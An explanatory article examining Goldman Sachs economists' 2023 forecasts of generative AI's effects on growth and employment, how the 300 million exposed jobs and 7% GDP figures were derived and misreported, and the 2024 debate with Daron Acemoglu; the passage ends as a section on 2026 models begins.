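# Jan Hatzius and Goldman Sachs forecasts of generative AI's effects on growth and jobs

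## How the March 2023 report counted 300 million exposed jobs

Jan Hatzius is the chief economist and head of research at the American investment bank Goldman Sachs. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, his team published an early study of how generative AI, software that produces new text, images or computer code on request, could affect the world economy. The team estimated that the technology could eventually raise annual world output by 7% and expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Many people who repeated the second figure mistook it for a forecast of job losses.

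Hatzius joined Goldman's Frankfurt office in 1997 and moved to New York two years later. He became a partner in 2008 and, according to the bank's profile of him, took his present post in 2020. Fortune (2024) credited him with foreseeing the financial crash of 2008 and with predicting early, in 2022, that the US economy would manage a "soft landing", in which inflation falls without a recession. In 2009, 2011 and 2025, he won Arizona State University's Lawrence R. Klein Award for the most accurate US forecasts over the previous four years. Nobody else has won it three times, according to *Goldman Sachs chief economist earns ASU's top forecasting award for third time* (ASU News, 2025). This record is in near-term forecasting, and it is weaker evidence about a ten-year estimate for a new technology, where there is much less past data to go on.

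Hatzius's part in the AI estimates was mainly to endorse them. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, dated 26 March 2023, lists four names on its cover: Hatzius, Joseph Briggs, Devesh Kodnani and Giovanni Pierdomenico. Hatzius comes first, but the title is tagged "(Briggs/Kodnani)", and only Briggs and Kodnani are named at the end of the text. All four certified that the report expressed their own views.

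Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so a country can raise its GDP by working more or by producing more per hour. Economists give changes in a growth rate in percentage points. If growth goes from 1.5% a year to 3%, it has risen by 1.5 points, although the rate has doubled.

Work is exposed to automation if AI could technically do it. Exposure doesn't measure whether a firm would find the software worth paying for, or what happens to the person who does the work now. A 2023 NZ Herald article described the question behind exposure studies as how much work technology could take over if cost were no object and the only goal were to automate as much as possible.

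### From tasks to a quarter of US work

Briggs and Kodnani started from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance and difficulty. They used its data on more than 900 occupations. They classed 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity as exposed to AI. Most of the 13 involve handling information or paperwork, such as analyzing data, checking documents against rules, scheduling, keeping records and routine administration. They based the selection on existing literature about the probable uses of generative AI and did not test any AI system on the tasks.

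They then had to decide how hard a task AI could manage. O*NET rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and in their baseline, or central scenario, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could do anything up to 4. Their examples come from the activity of analyzing data:

- Difficulty 2: skim a short article for its main point. (Their appendix puts the same example at 1.)
- Difficulty 4: work out the interest cost of financing a new building.
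- Difficulty 6: analyze the cost of medical care services for all US hospitals.

For interpreting information, explaining how foreign tax laws apply to US exports is a level 4 task, and explaining a complex physics experiment to a general audience is a level 6 task. The cutoff at 4 was a judgment about a technology that was changing quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month.

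Briggs and Kodnani estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could replace by averaging over its essential tasks, giving more weight to the important and complex ones. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

The example below illustrates the arithmetic with an invented occupation, a town hall permit clerk, and made-up ratings. Briggs and Kodnani do not print their exact formula, so the weight here is importance times difficulty.

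| Activity | Importance | Difficulty | Weight | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing application forms | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Booking appointments and filing | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Checking complicated applications against the rules | 5 | 5 | 25 | No, too difficult |
| Dealing with the public at the counter | 5 | 3 | 15 | No, not one of the 13 activities |

The weights add up to 60, and exposed tasks account for 20 of that, so AI could do a third of the clerk's work. Three such clerks therefore count as the equivalent of one full-time job exposed to automation, even though AI could not do the whole job of any of them. The 300 million figure is the same kind of total, adding up parts of a much larger number of jobs.

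Briggs and Kodnani found that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree, and that AI could replace between 25% and 50% of the workload in most of those. After weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it, they estimated that 25% of all work in the US was exposed, and 24% in the euro area.

The share varied widely by type of work. It was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 37% in architecture and engineering, but 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance and repair. In computer and mathematical occupations it was 29%, only a little above average. In farming, fishing and forestry it was 28%, which is odd given the rule about outdoor work, and Briggs and Kodnani do not explain it.

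They also varied their assumptions. If AI could only do tasks up to difficulty 2, the exposed share of US work would fall from 25% to 14%. If it could do tasks up to difficulty 6, the share would rise only to 27%. They summarized the range as 15% to 35%, with the top figure coming from a scenario in which AI works together with robots and existing machinery, so that physical jobs count as well.

Assuming a more powerful AI adds surprisingly little to the estimate. Raising the limit to 5 would take the invented clerk from 33% exposed to 75%, yet raising it to 6 barely changes the figure for the US workforce. Most of the work that Briggs and Kodnani left out must therefore have been outside their 13 activities or in jobs they had excluded as physical. They don't describe a scenario with a longer list of activities, though the list seems to matter more than the limit.

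The Goldman Sachs economists considered their 25% estimate conservative compared with earlier research, some of which also counted robotics and related technologies. In the best-known earlier estimate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University found in 2013 that 47% of US jobs could be automated.

### Substituted, complemented and unaffected jobs

A job that is 30% exposed and a job that is 80% exposed will probably have different futures, so Briggs and Kodnani sorted jobs into groups. Where at least 50% of the weighted tasks were exposed, they labelled the job as likely to be substituted by AI. Where the figure was 10% to 49%, they expected AI to complement the worker, doing part of the job while the person did the rest. Below 10% they expected no effect. On this basis AI would substitute for 7% of current US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. (The 7%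 has nothing to do with the 7% of world GDP.)

Briggs and Kodnani say they assumed these cutoffs "for illustration", and they cite no evidence that employers start to eliminate a job once AI can do half of it. An employer might cut staff at 30% by giving two people the work of three, or might keep everyone at 60% because cheaper work brings in more customers. Briggs and Kodnani concede part of this point, writing that the outcome depends on how demand for labor and the content of jobs change in response. Their productivity estimate still uses the 7% as the share of workers whom AI fully displaces.

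The figure also depends heavily on which tasks count as exposed. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same 50% threshold and found that about 42% of current jobs passed it, six times Goldman's 7%. It classified tasks differently, counting 75.5% of office and administrative work as exposed, compared with Goldman's 46%. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor, used its own method and got a much lower result. According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category. The ILO figure covers the whole world, where a smaller share of people work in offices, so it is not directly comparable with Goldman's. Still, these estimates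 vary enough that Goldman's 7% is best read as the result of one set of definitions.

### From 18% of work to 300 million jobs

Briggs and Kodnani extended the estimate to the rest of the world by adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. They concluded that AI could automate 18% of work globally. A CNBC story that ran in the Midwest Times as *Goldman Sachs says generative AI could impact 300 million jobs* listed Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United States as the most exposed places in the analysis, and mainland China, Nigeria, Vietnam, Kenya and India as the least. In a later forecast, Briggs and Kodnani put the share at around 25% of labor tasks in advanced economies and 10% to 20% of work in emerging ones.

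It is not clear how the report derives 300 million jobs from the 18% figure. The text does not give the number of workers to which the 18% applies, and the chart accompanying the estimate shows shares of work.

If 300 million jobs are 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion. But roughly twice that many people have jobs. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2023) estimated that 214 million workers, about 6.4% of employed people, lived in extreme poverty in 2022, which implies that around 3.3 billion people were employed. Eighteen percent of that would be about 600 million jobs.

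There are several possible explanations, all of them guesses. Briggs and Kodnani may have counted only the countries that Goldman's economists cover, as they did in their estimate of world productivity. They may have left out farm workers in emerging economies, or converted part-time work into full-time jobs. Leaving out informal workers fits less well because the ILO put their number at around 2 billion, which would leave only about 1.3 billion workers.

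Three hundred million jobs is about 9% of world employment, half of what an 18% share would be. Digital Trends equated the two figures, telling its readers that 300 million jobs was "as much as 18% of the global workforce".

### How "exposed" became "lost"

Goldman sent the report to clients on a Sunday evening, and the first news stories followed within a day or two. Some were careful. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* credited economists "led by Jan Hatzius" and opened with productivity, and CNBC wrote in its headline that AI "could impact" 300 million jobs. The markets site ForexLive got the numbers right but presented the text as Hatzius's own work.

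CNN's story, which CTV ran as *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI*, began with the accurate phrase "automated in some way". Further down, it reported that the economists thought job losses were likely. It also gave the gain in GDP as 7% "annually", but Briggs and Kodnani had put it at 7% over ten years.

Other outlets used different verbs. On 29 March SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, published *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), which said Goldman's economists predicted that AI "could" eliminate that many jobs. Silicon Republic published *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023) the same day. Digital Trends wrote that the jobs "could be lost". Fox Business went furthest, stating in *Tech expert gives AI wake-up call* that hundreds of millions of white-collar workers "will see their jobs get replaced"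 within five years, though Briggs and Kodnani had given no such date.

In its public summary of the research, Goldman correctly used the word "expose" and warned plainly that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs. In July 2023, KDnuggets' *Will 300 million Jobs really be Exposed or Lost to AI Replacement?* reviewed the original report and found it much more cautious than the headlines. A Forbes writer, for example, had taken the report to suggest that AI would "diminish" jobs that Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to complement.

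Briggs and Kodnani themselves wrote of "significant disruption" to the labor market, and they cited two studies of how technology has affected jobs. David Autor and colleagues found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which suggests that new kinds of work eventually absorb the people whom machines displace. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, however, found that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. From this Briggs and Kodnani concluded that the direct effect of generative AI on the demand for labor could be negative in the near term. CNN's "likely" exaggerated what they had written.

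Economists who commented that year also argued mostly about jobs. In an April 2023 column, Diane Coyle of Cambridge University cited the 300 million figure as a sign of the disruption to come, and said the same tools could bring the productivity growth needed to raise living standards. Frey and Osborne titled their comment for Oxford University *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*.

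Dario Perkins, an economist at the consultancy TS Lombard, told an interviewer that "technological unemployment is a myth". He argued that cash machines took over the routine part of a bank teller's job and left tellers free to do more valuable work. Verdict, a technology news site, presented this as a rebuttal of Goldman, which it wrongly said had predicted mass job losses. Briggs and Kodnani had in fact made much the same argument about new work. Verdict also compared the 300 million jobs with a World Economic Forum forecast of 97 million new jobs and saw "a large gulf" between them, but this comparison only makes sense if all 300 million jobs disappear.

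News outlets continued to misreport the figure in later years. In March 2024 Fortune placed the 300 million jobs in the US and Europe alone, although the figure was for the whole world. In October 2025 a 24/7 Wall St. headline, *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI* (2025), still described the exposed jobs as lost.

*How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?*, which Goldman published on 18 March 2026, repeats the estimate of 300 million jobs worldwide and 25% of US work hours, and separately gives a far smaller estimate of how many workers AI will displace. It still calls the jobs "exposed" but omits "the equivalent of" and "full-time". Without those words, a reader would naturally think AI could do the jobs of 300 million people, whereas Briggs and Kodnani had added up parts of many more than 300 million jobs.

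## How the report reached 7% of world GDP and what entered the forecasts

Briggs and Kodnani had to assume what would happen to workers whose work was exposed to AI before they could estimate the effect on economic growth. They concluded that widespread use of generative AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. That would double the recent rate, which they put at 1.5% a year. Bloomberg put it at 1.3% for the decade to 2022.

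### The three parts of the US estimate

Most of the gain comes from people who keep their jobs and produce more. Briggs and Kodnani assumed that workers whose jobs AI can partly do would spend at least some of the freed time on other productive work. They estimated the extra output from five academic studies of firms that had adopted AI. The studies found between 1.7 and 6.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 2.6.

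All five studies date from 2019 to 2022 and concern older kinds of AI. Briggs and Kodnani acknowledged that this made the results hard to extrapolate. Firms that adopt a technology early may also have the most to gain from it.

Later evidence from companies looks more impressive, but it covers individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman found a median productivity gain of around 30% among companies that measured AI's effect on specific tasks, mainly in customer support and software development, but no effect in the economy as a whole. If a task takes up a fifth of someone's week, doing it 30% more productively saves less than 5% of the week.

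The other two parts of the estimate concern displaced workers. In the baseline, about 7% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and most of them find new work that is only slightly less productive. In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make one unit a year. AI takes over all the work of seven of them, and the other 93 use it to make the same 100 units. Output per worker rises by 7.5%, but GDP doesn't change. If the seven then find jobs in which each makes 0.9 units, GDP rises to 106.3 units, while the gain in output per worker falls to 6.3%.

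Displacement can raise productivity even if the displaced workers never work again, but it adds to GDP only if they find other jobs. Briggs and Kodnani expected that they would, citing David Autor's finding that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They inferred that new occupations created by technology explain more than 85% of employment growth over the past 80 years. Their examples included web design and digital marketing, as well as jobs in health care and restaurants that grew because people had more money to spend.

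But Autor's finding covers eight decades, and the productivity estimate depends on displaced workers finding good jobs within about ten years. The finding also doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. When an interviewer for Goldman Sachs (2024) raised the finding with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, he replied that technology's effect was "not a law of nature" and depended on what people invent and how they use it.

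Acemoglu's earlier work with Pascual Restrepo is more direct evidence against the baseline. They found that new roles roughly offset displacement in the first decades after the Second World War and fell behind only in the period of computers and office software, which is probably the closest precedent for generative AI. Briggs and Kodnani said productivity would rise even if demand for labor fell. They may well be right, but they offer no scenario in which displaced workers have trouble finding new jobs.

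### The electric motor and the personal computer

Briggs and Kodnani compared their estimate with the productivity booms that followed the electric motor, which they date to about 1890, and the personal computer, which they date to 1981. In both cases, they wrote, the boom began about 20 years later, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Annual productivity growth was then around 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years, the same as their estimate for AI.

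This match is weaker support than it looks. The baseline assumes the same timing as the two historical cases, with gains starting when half of firms have adopted AI and arriving over ten years. If Briggs and Kodnani had spread the same total gain over 20 years, they would have got about 0.7 points a year, which would not have matched. They also compared AI only with technologies that produced a boom, though a technology that spread widely but did little for productivity would be just as relevant.

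The history is more useful as a warning about timing, since twenty years after the release of ChatGPT would be 2042. Briggs and Kodnani thought AI might spread faster because people can use it in ordinary language, and noted that ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days. But people trying a chatbot at home don't count toward their threshold, which concerns businesses. In the summer of 2023, Goldman Sachs pointed out that only 4% of US firms in a 2021 survey had reported using AI in their business processes. Firms would also have to spend heavily on equipment, training and new ways of working before they saw most of the benefit.

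### How far the estimate could move

Briggs and Kodnani called the 1.5 points "admittedly quite large and highly uncertain" and calculated eight alternatives.

| Scenario | Extra US productivity growth per year, in points |
|---|---|
| Much weaker AI (tasks up to difficulty 2) | 0.3 |
| Adoption period of 30 years | 0.5 |
| Adoption period of 20 years | 0.7 |
| Slightly weaker AI | 0.8 |
| No displaced workers | 1.3 in the chart, 1.2 in the text |
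| **Baseline** (difficulty 4, ten years, 7% displaced) | **1.5** |
| Slightly stronger AI | 2.4 |
| Many more displaced workers | 2.4 |
| Much stronger AI (tasks up to difficulty 6) | 2.9 |

They give no probabilities for these scenarios. Slower adoption spreads about the same total gain over more years, so the yearly gain falls to about a half or a third of the baseline. Assuming no displacement makes little difference, because the workers who would have lost their jobs become more productive in them instead.

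Assuming stronger AI, by raising the limit from difficulty 4 to difficulty 6, nearly doubles the productivity gain but barely changes the exposed share of US work. Briggs and Kodnani don't explain why. The extra tasks may push many jobs past the 50% mark, where they count the worker as displaced. If so, the top of the range depends heavily on a cutoff they chose for illustration.

The 1.5 points also depend on wide adoption, for which Briggs and Kodnani gave no date. Comparisons with other figures can leave these conditions out. A table of forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the Goldman report as 1.5% of extra growth a year. Goldman's actual growth forecast, published later, was much lower.

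### From 1.4 points a year to 7% of world GDP

Briggs and Kodnani extended the US result to other countries by adjusting for the industries people work in. For the countries Goldman covers, they estimated an average gain of 1.4 points a year over ten years, though they expected emerging economies to see it later. They wrote that this implied a rise of 7%, or almost $7 trillion, in annual world GDP over ten years.

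But a gain of 1.4% a year for ten years compounds to about 15%:

1.014¹⁰ ≈ 1.149

The report does not show how 15% became 7%. Goldman's limited coverage of countries can't be the whole reason. Its forecasts cover the US, China, the euro area and Japan, which together produce more than half of world GDP, so a 15% rise there would add more than 7% to world GDP even if every other country gained nothing.

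Goldman later gave a partial explanation. In July 2023 The National (2023) reported the bank's view that AI could "directly" raise world GDP by 7%, or closer to 13% if very few workers are permanently displaced and the capital stock grows in line with labor productivity. The capital stock is the buildings, machines, software and other equipment that people work with. If workers become more effective but have to share the same equipment, output rises by less than their effectiveness does.

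In figures published in 2024, Briggs multiplied a 15% gain by labor's 62% share of output to get about 9%, the part of the gain that does not depend on additional capital. Some permanent job losses could then reduce that 9% to 7%. This is only a guess at the method, because Goldman's explanation, as The National reported it, did not include a calculation.

If the guess is right, the report's two best-known growth figures rest on different assumptions. The 1.5-point figure would be based on most displaced workers finding new jobs, while the 7% figure would allow for a good number who don't. Goldman Sachs put both figures in the same sentence of its public summary without explaining the difference or mentioning that the 1.5 points applied to the US.

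*Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says* (Cabral, 2023) reported that by October 2023 the bank had raised its forecast of the long-run boost from 7–13% to 10–15%. For the new range, the bank assumed that AI would not permanently displace workers and that capital would keep up, so much of the apparent increase from the original 7% came from more favorable assumptions.

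### What Goldman put into its forecasts

Briggs and Kodnani wrote in March 2023 that they had left these effects out of Goldman's baseline forecasts because AI's capabilities and the timing of adoption were too uncertain. Goldman changed its forecasts at the end of October 2023, by much less than a reader of the March report might have expected. It forecast that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. Bloomberg's Anstey also reported the figures for other large economies.

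| Economy | Points added by AI | Year | Forecast GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.4 | 2034 | 2.3% |
| Euro area | 0.3 | 2034 | 1.4% |
| Japan | 0.3 | 2033 | 0.9% |
| China | 0.2 | 2034 | 3.2% |

The US boost for 2034 is about a quarter of the 1.5 percentage points in the March report. If the boost grows evenly from 2027, US GDP in 2034 would be about 2% higher than Goldman had previously forecast.

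Part of the difference is timing, since Goldman Sachs expected broad adoption to speed up only in the second half of the 2020s in the US, and later in most other places. Briggs and Kodnani also made two deductions.

The first adjustment corrected for double counting. Goldman's forecasts already assumed continued technological progress, and investment in information and communication technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. A company may buy AI tools instead of another new system that would also have raised productivity, and the forecast already included the gain from that other system.

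The second deduction was for a slowing trend. Cabral quoted Briggs and Kodnani on research suggesting that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, tends to grow linearly, rising by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage. An index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows by 2% in the first year, but by only 1.3% once it reaches 150. Growth would therefore have slowed without AI, and some of AI's contribution would only offset that slowdown.

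The 0.4 points therefore measure how much Goldman changed its forecast, which is less than the total effect it expected from AI. Briggs later estimated the total effect, without either deduction, at 6.1% of US GDP by 2034.

The second deduction also assumes that AI will not start a new era of faster growth. According to Anstey, the Goldman team counted only three such breaks since the 1500s and did not put AI on the same level as the industrial revolution or the adoption of electricity. Seven months earlier, the March report had used the example of the electric motor to support a large estimate of how much AI might add. The two positions are in tension but compatible, since AI could speed up growth for ten years without changing the long-run trend.

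### Hatzius's view and the April 2024 review

Hatzius told CNN in March 2024 that AI was "a productivity enhancer" and that it was "very, very likely" that a large number of workers would become more productive (Egan, *He predicted the ’08 crash*). He said AI would "destroy employment in some areas" and that innovation would create jobs elsewhere. He found it difficult to say how the two would balance in the short term, but was much more confident that AI could add significantly to growth over time.

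That is close to what Briggs and Kodnani had written, though Hatzius sounded more certain about growth than their range of 0.3 to 2.9 points suggests. Confino (2024), in *The Goldman economist who predicted the financial crash and soft landing*, reported that Hatzius expected most of the AI-related growth at the end of the 2020s or the start of the 2030s. Goldman forecast that AI would make growth 0.4 points faster in 2034, after smaller boosts in earlier years. Confino called this a "0.4% GDP boost", which sounds like a single gain in the level of GDP.

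A few weeks later, Goldman analysts reviewed the first year of evidence and found that investment was far ahead of use (Boughedda, 2024). Semiconductor makers' revenues had risen by more than 50% since early 2023, and revised revenue forecasts implied an extra $250 billion a year of investment in AI hardware through 2025. But fewer than 5% of companies said they used generative AI in regular production. In the March 2023 report, Goldman had expected the productivity boom to start when around 50% of companies were using it.

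In an interview published by Goldman Sachs, Briggs said that many executives saw AI's potential but knew little about it, worried about privacy and security, or feared investing too much in an early version. He was encouraged by studies of a few specific uses, which found an average productivity gain of about 25%.

The review found almost no job losses from generative AI. Briggs said companies had attributed fewer than 20,000 layoffs to it, under 0.1% of all the cases in which people left or lost a job. Unemployment had moved in the same way in highly exposed occupations as in others. He thought the overall effect on employment had probably been positive so far, because employers were advertising for people with AI skills. But so few firms were using the technology that these figures gave little indication of what would happen once most did.

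Briggs left the forecast unchanged, explaining that it assumed no boost from AI before 2027. Weak productivity figures in 2024, 2025 or 2026 therefore could not show it was wrong, and adoption was the only part that anyone could check before then. After the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew wide attention in early 2025, Briggs wrote that adoption might come sooner, but Goldman Sachs still expected the effect on US productivity to begin in 2027 and peak in the early 2030s. That autumn, Goldman Sachs projected that US productivity would grow by an average of about 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, far short of the doubling in the 2023 baseline.

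## The 2024 dispute with Daron Acemoglu over the size of the gain

In spring 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that autumn, estimated that AI would add far less to the US economy over ten years than Goldman expected. Briggs and Kodnani had cited his earlier work on displaced workers. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) listed Goldman's 7% gain in world GDP and its 1.5 points of extra US productivity growth among the forecasts he wanted to check.

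Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP). If a firm buys more computers and its staff produce more, labor productivity rises, but TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra equipment can account for.

### How Acemoglu reached 0.66%

Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, which states that in a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of GDP. If an activity makes up 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by 0.5%. Acemoglu therefore needed only the share of GDP made up of tasks that AI would affect within ten years and the average cost saving on those tasks.

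To estimate the share, Acemoglu started from a study in which Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 classify more than 19,000 O*NET tasks. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. After weighting occupations by their total pay, he found that about 20% of US work was exposed (Briggs gives the figure as 19.9%). He then used an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. He applied the 23% to every kind of AI.

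Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging the results of two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that office workers finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff dealt with queries 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average, 27%, is a saving on labor only. Labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is smaller.

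- Tasks affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%
- Saving on total costs: 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144, or 14.4%
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

The April 2024 draft had a slightly higher limit of 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

Acemoglu considered even 0.66% an upper limit, because the experiments had tested work that was easy for AI to learn. He classed about 27% of the exposed work, such as advising and diagnosing, as hard, meaning it has no clear measure of success or no simple rule for achieving it. Nobody had measured the savings on such work, so he assumed 7% of labor costs, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in customer service. This reduced his estimate of the TFP gain to about 0.53%. Allowing for the extra investment AI would attract, he put the gain in GDP at about 0.9%,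 or at most 1.4% to 1.56% if investment responded strongly.

The 23% is the weakest number in the calculation. Acemoglu wrote that extending it from computer vision to all AI was "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source for it. The share of profitable tasks could well be higher for language models, because thousands of firms can use the same model, while a firm may have to pay for a vision system built around its own products.

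Acemoglu also left out new products and new kinds of work. He accepted that these could in principle add more than the savings on existing tasks, but he saw little AI research aimed at creating them. Some new activities, such as manipulative advertising or the arms race between hackers and security firms, could also raise GDP while making people worse off. In a calculation he called very speculative, AI appeared to raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

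### Briggs's reply

In June 2024, Goldman published Acemoglu's case alongside its own in *Gen AI*, a report edited by Nathan and Grimberg (2024). Briggs, rather than Hatzius, answered for the bank's economists. His baseline was that generative AI would raise US labor productivity and GDP by 15% once firms had fully adopted it, provided that investment kept pace. When only labor's 62% share of output is counted, this is a total factor productivity (TFP) gain of 9.2%, the figure comparable to Acemoglu's.

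Briggs then divided the gap between 0.53% and 9.2% into five parts. The last column below is a judgment about each part and does not come from his chart.

| Step | Points | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu's TFP estimate** | **0.5** | |
| More tasks exposed | 0.3 | Measurement |
| Automating exposed tasks that do not yet pay | 4.3 | Mostly timing |
| Using a wider set of cost-saving studies | 0.9 | Measurement |
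| More output from workers who keep their jobs | 0.8 | Mechanism |
| Workers moving to other jobs, and new tasks | 2.4 | Mechanism |
| **Goldman's TFP estimate** | **9.2** | |
| Capital deepening (more equipment per worker) | about 6 | |
| **Goldman's GDP estimate** | **15** | |

The wider set of studies includes an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers using an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had excluded it because the task was simple and the assistant's developers had trained it extensively on similar code. Including it raises the average saving on labor from 27% to 36%.

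Acemoglu's formula multiplies the share of tasks by the saving, so the size of each step depends on which number changes first. Briggs calculated the steps in two orders and averaged the results. He did not print the arithmetic, and the formula doesn't quite reproduce his results. With Goldman's 25% of tasks and the higher saving, the formula gives a TFP gain of 4.8%, while Briggs's first three steps reach 6%. Goldman's higher figure for labor's share of output explains part of the difference.

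### How much of the gap is timing

Acemoglu told Nathan that the two forecasts differed more over timing than over what the technology could eventually do. That is consistent with about half of the gap, the 4.3 points from tasks that AI could do but that Acemoglu expected to remain too expensive to automate. Briggs was "very sympathetic" to this argument and conceded that many of these tasks might still not be cost-effective to automate in ten years. He expected that they eventually would be, because new technologies usually get cheaper and an application, once built, costs little to extend to more users.

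Comparing 9.2% with 0.53% also overstates the disagreement. Briggs described both as gains over the next decade, but the 9.2% comes from the 15% that he expected after full adoption, for which he gave no date. For 2034, he estimated a 6.1% gain in GDP, against Acemoglu's 0.9%, so Goldman's figure is about seven times Acemoglu's over the same period, rather than seventeen. The report's introduction added to the confusion by giving 9% for productivity and 6.1% for GDP as if they belonged to the same scenario.

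Changing one assumption in Acemoglu's formula closes most of the ten-year gap. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks, the formula would give a TFP gain of 2.9% and, with his basic allowance for investment, a GDP gain of about 5%, not far from Briggs's 6.1%. This calculation doesn't assume that AI creates any new kinds of work.

The disagreement over mechanism is harder to resolve by waiting. Briggs said that Acemoglu ignored the gains from displaced workers moving to other jobs. This is only partly right, because Acemoglu's model assumes that everyone finds work. Suppose software costing $73 does work that used to cost $100. The worker is free to produce $100 of something else, but the software costs $73, so the economy gains $27. If the software cost almost nothing, the gain would be nearly $100. Goldman's treatment of displaced workers is closer to the second case, so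 some of the 2.4 points is probably another disagreement about cost. The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% can't settle this disagreement, because they timed people who were still doing the work with AI's help.

The rest of the 2.4 points depends on new kinds of work. Briggs relied on Autor's finding about new occupations, while Acemoglu in effect counted the gain from new work as zero. Zero is almost certainly too low for a technology this general, but Briggs had no direct evidence that enough new work would appear within ten years.

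Hulten's theorem also holds only for small changes, where the knock-on effects of workers and money moving around the economy are small enough to ignore. Ignoring them is reasonable if AI affects 4.6% of tasks, but much less so if it affects 25%.

### Covello and the trillion dollars

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, was more skeptical than Acemoglu. In the same report, he put the cost of building AI infrastructure at more than $1 trillion over several years and asked what problem AI would solve that was worth so much. He argued that the internet had been cheap from the start, so Amazon could undercut bookshops immediately, whereas AI was replacing low-paid work with very expensive technology. His team had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

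Covello also doubted that costs would fall far enough, because Nvidia had no serious competitor in AI chips. Kash Rangan, who covered software companies for Goldman, disagreed, pointing out that a server that cost $64,000 in 1997 could be replaced within three years by a system costing a fiftieth as much. Eric Sheridan, the bank's internet analyst, added that AI spending was not unusually high relative to the revenues of the companies doing it.

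Covello was mainly asking whether investors would get their money back, not whether AI would raise GDP. He expected competition to eliminate the profits from greater efficiency, since a company's rivals could buy the same tools. In that case customers would benefit through lower prices, and Briggs's estimate could be right even if investors lost money.

The report presented a debate, and Goldman's economists had not changed their forecast, but readers could easily mistake it for the bank's verdict on AI. Its subtitle was "too much spend, too little benefit?", and in its public summary Goldman Sachs wrote that the spending had "little to show for it so far" without naming any of the contributors. A journalist who read only that would not have known that Briggs, Rangan and Sheridan all expected AI to pay off.

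### Forecasts far above Goldman's

Other economists thought Goldman's estimate was much too low. Acemoglu cites a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP grows by 100% over ten years in the baseline scenario, or about 7% a year, and by 300% in a more aggressive one, or about 15% a year. Goldman's 15%, by contrast, was the total gain after full adoption. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that many academic economists were among those predicting immense effects.

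These forecasts depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the tasks people do. Goldman's method cannot produce growth on that scale because it assumes that people will still do three-quarters of the work. The supply of workers would therefore limit output, however productive AI became in the other quarter. If AI could do nearly everything, an economy could grow by adding machines, which could help build more machines.

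Briggs called such outcomes "possible but premature", because forecasts of them generally assumed AI far more capable than the best models of the time. This was a fair reason to leave them out of a baseline in 2024, but it weakens as the models improve. Goldman's highest 2023 scenario, at 2.9 points a year, was far below them.

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that very large gains would need "something close to AGI". The optimists agree with him on this, but he doubted that such AI was near.

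### What better models have changed by 2026

The March 2023 report assumed that AI could do tasks up to difficulty 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale. By late 2026, that limit was too low for much of the work people do on computers.

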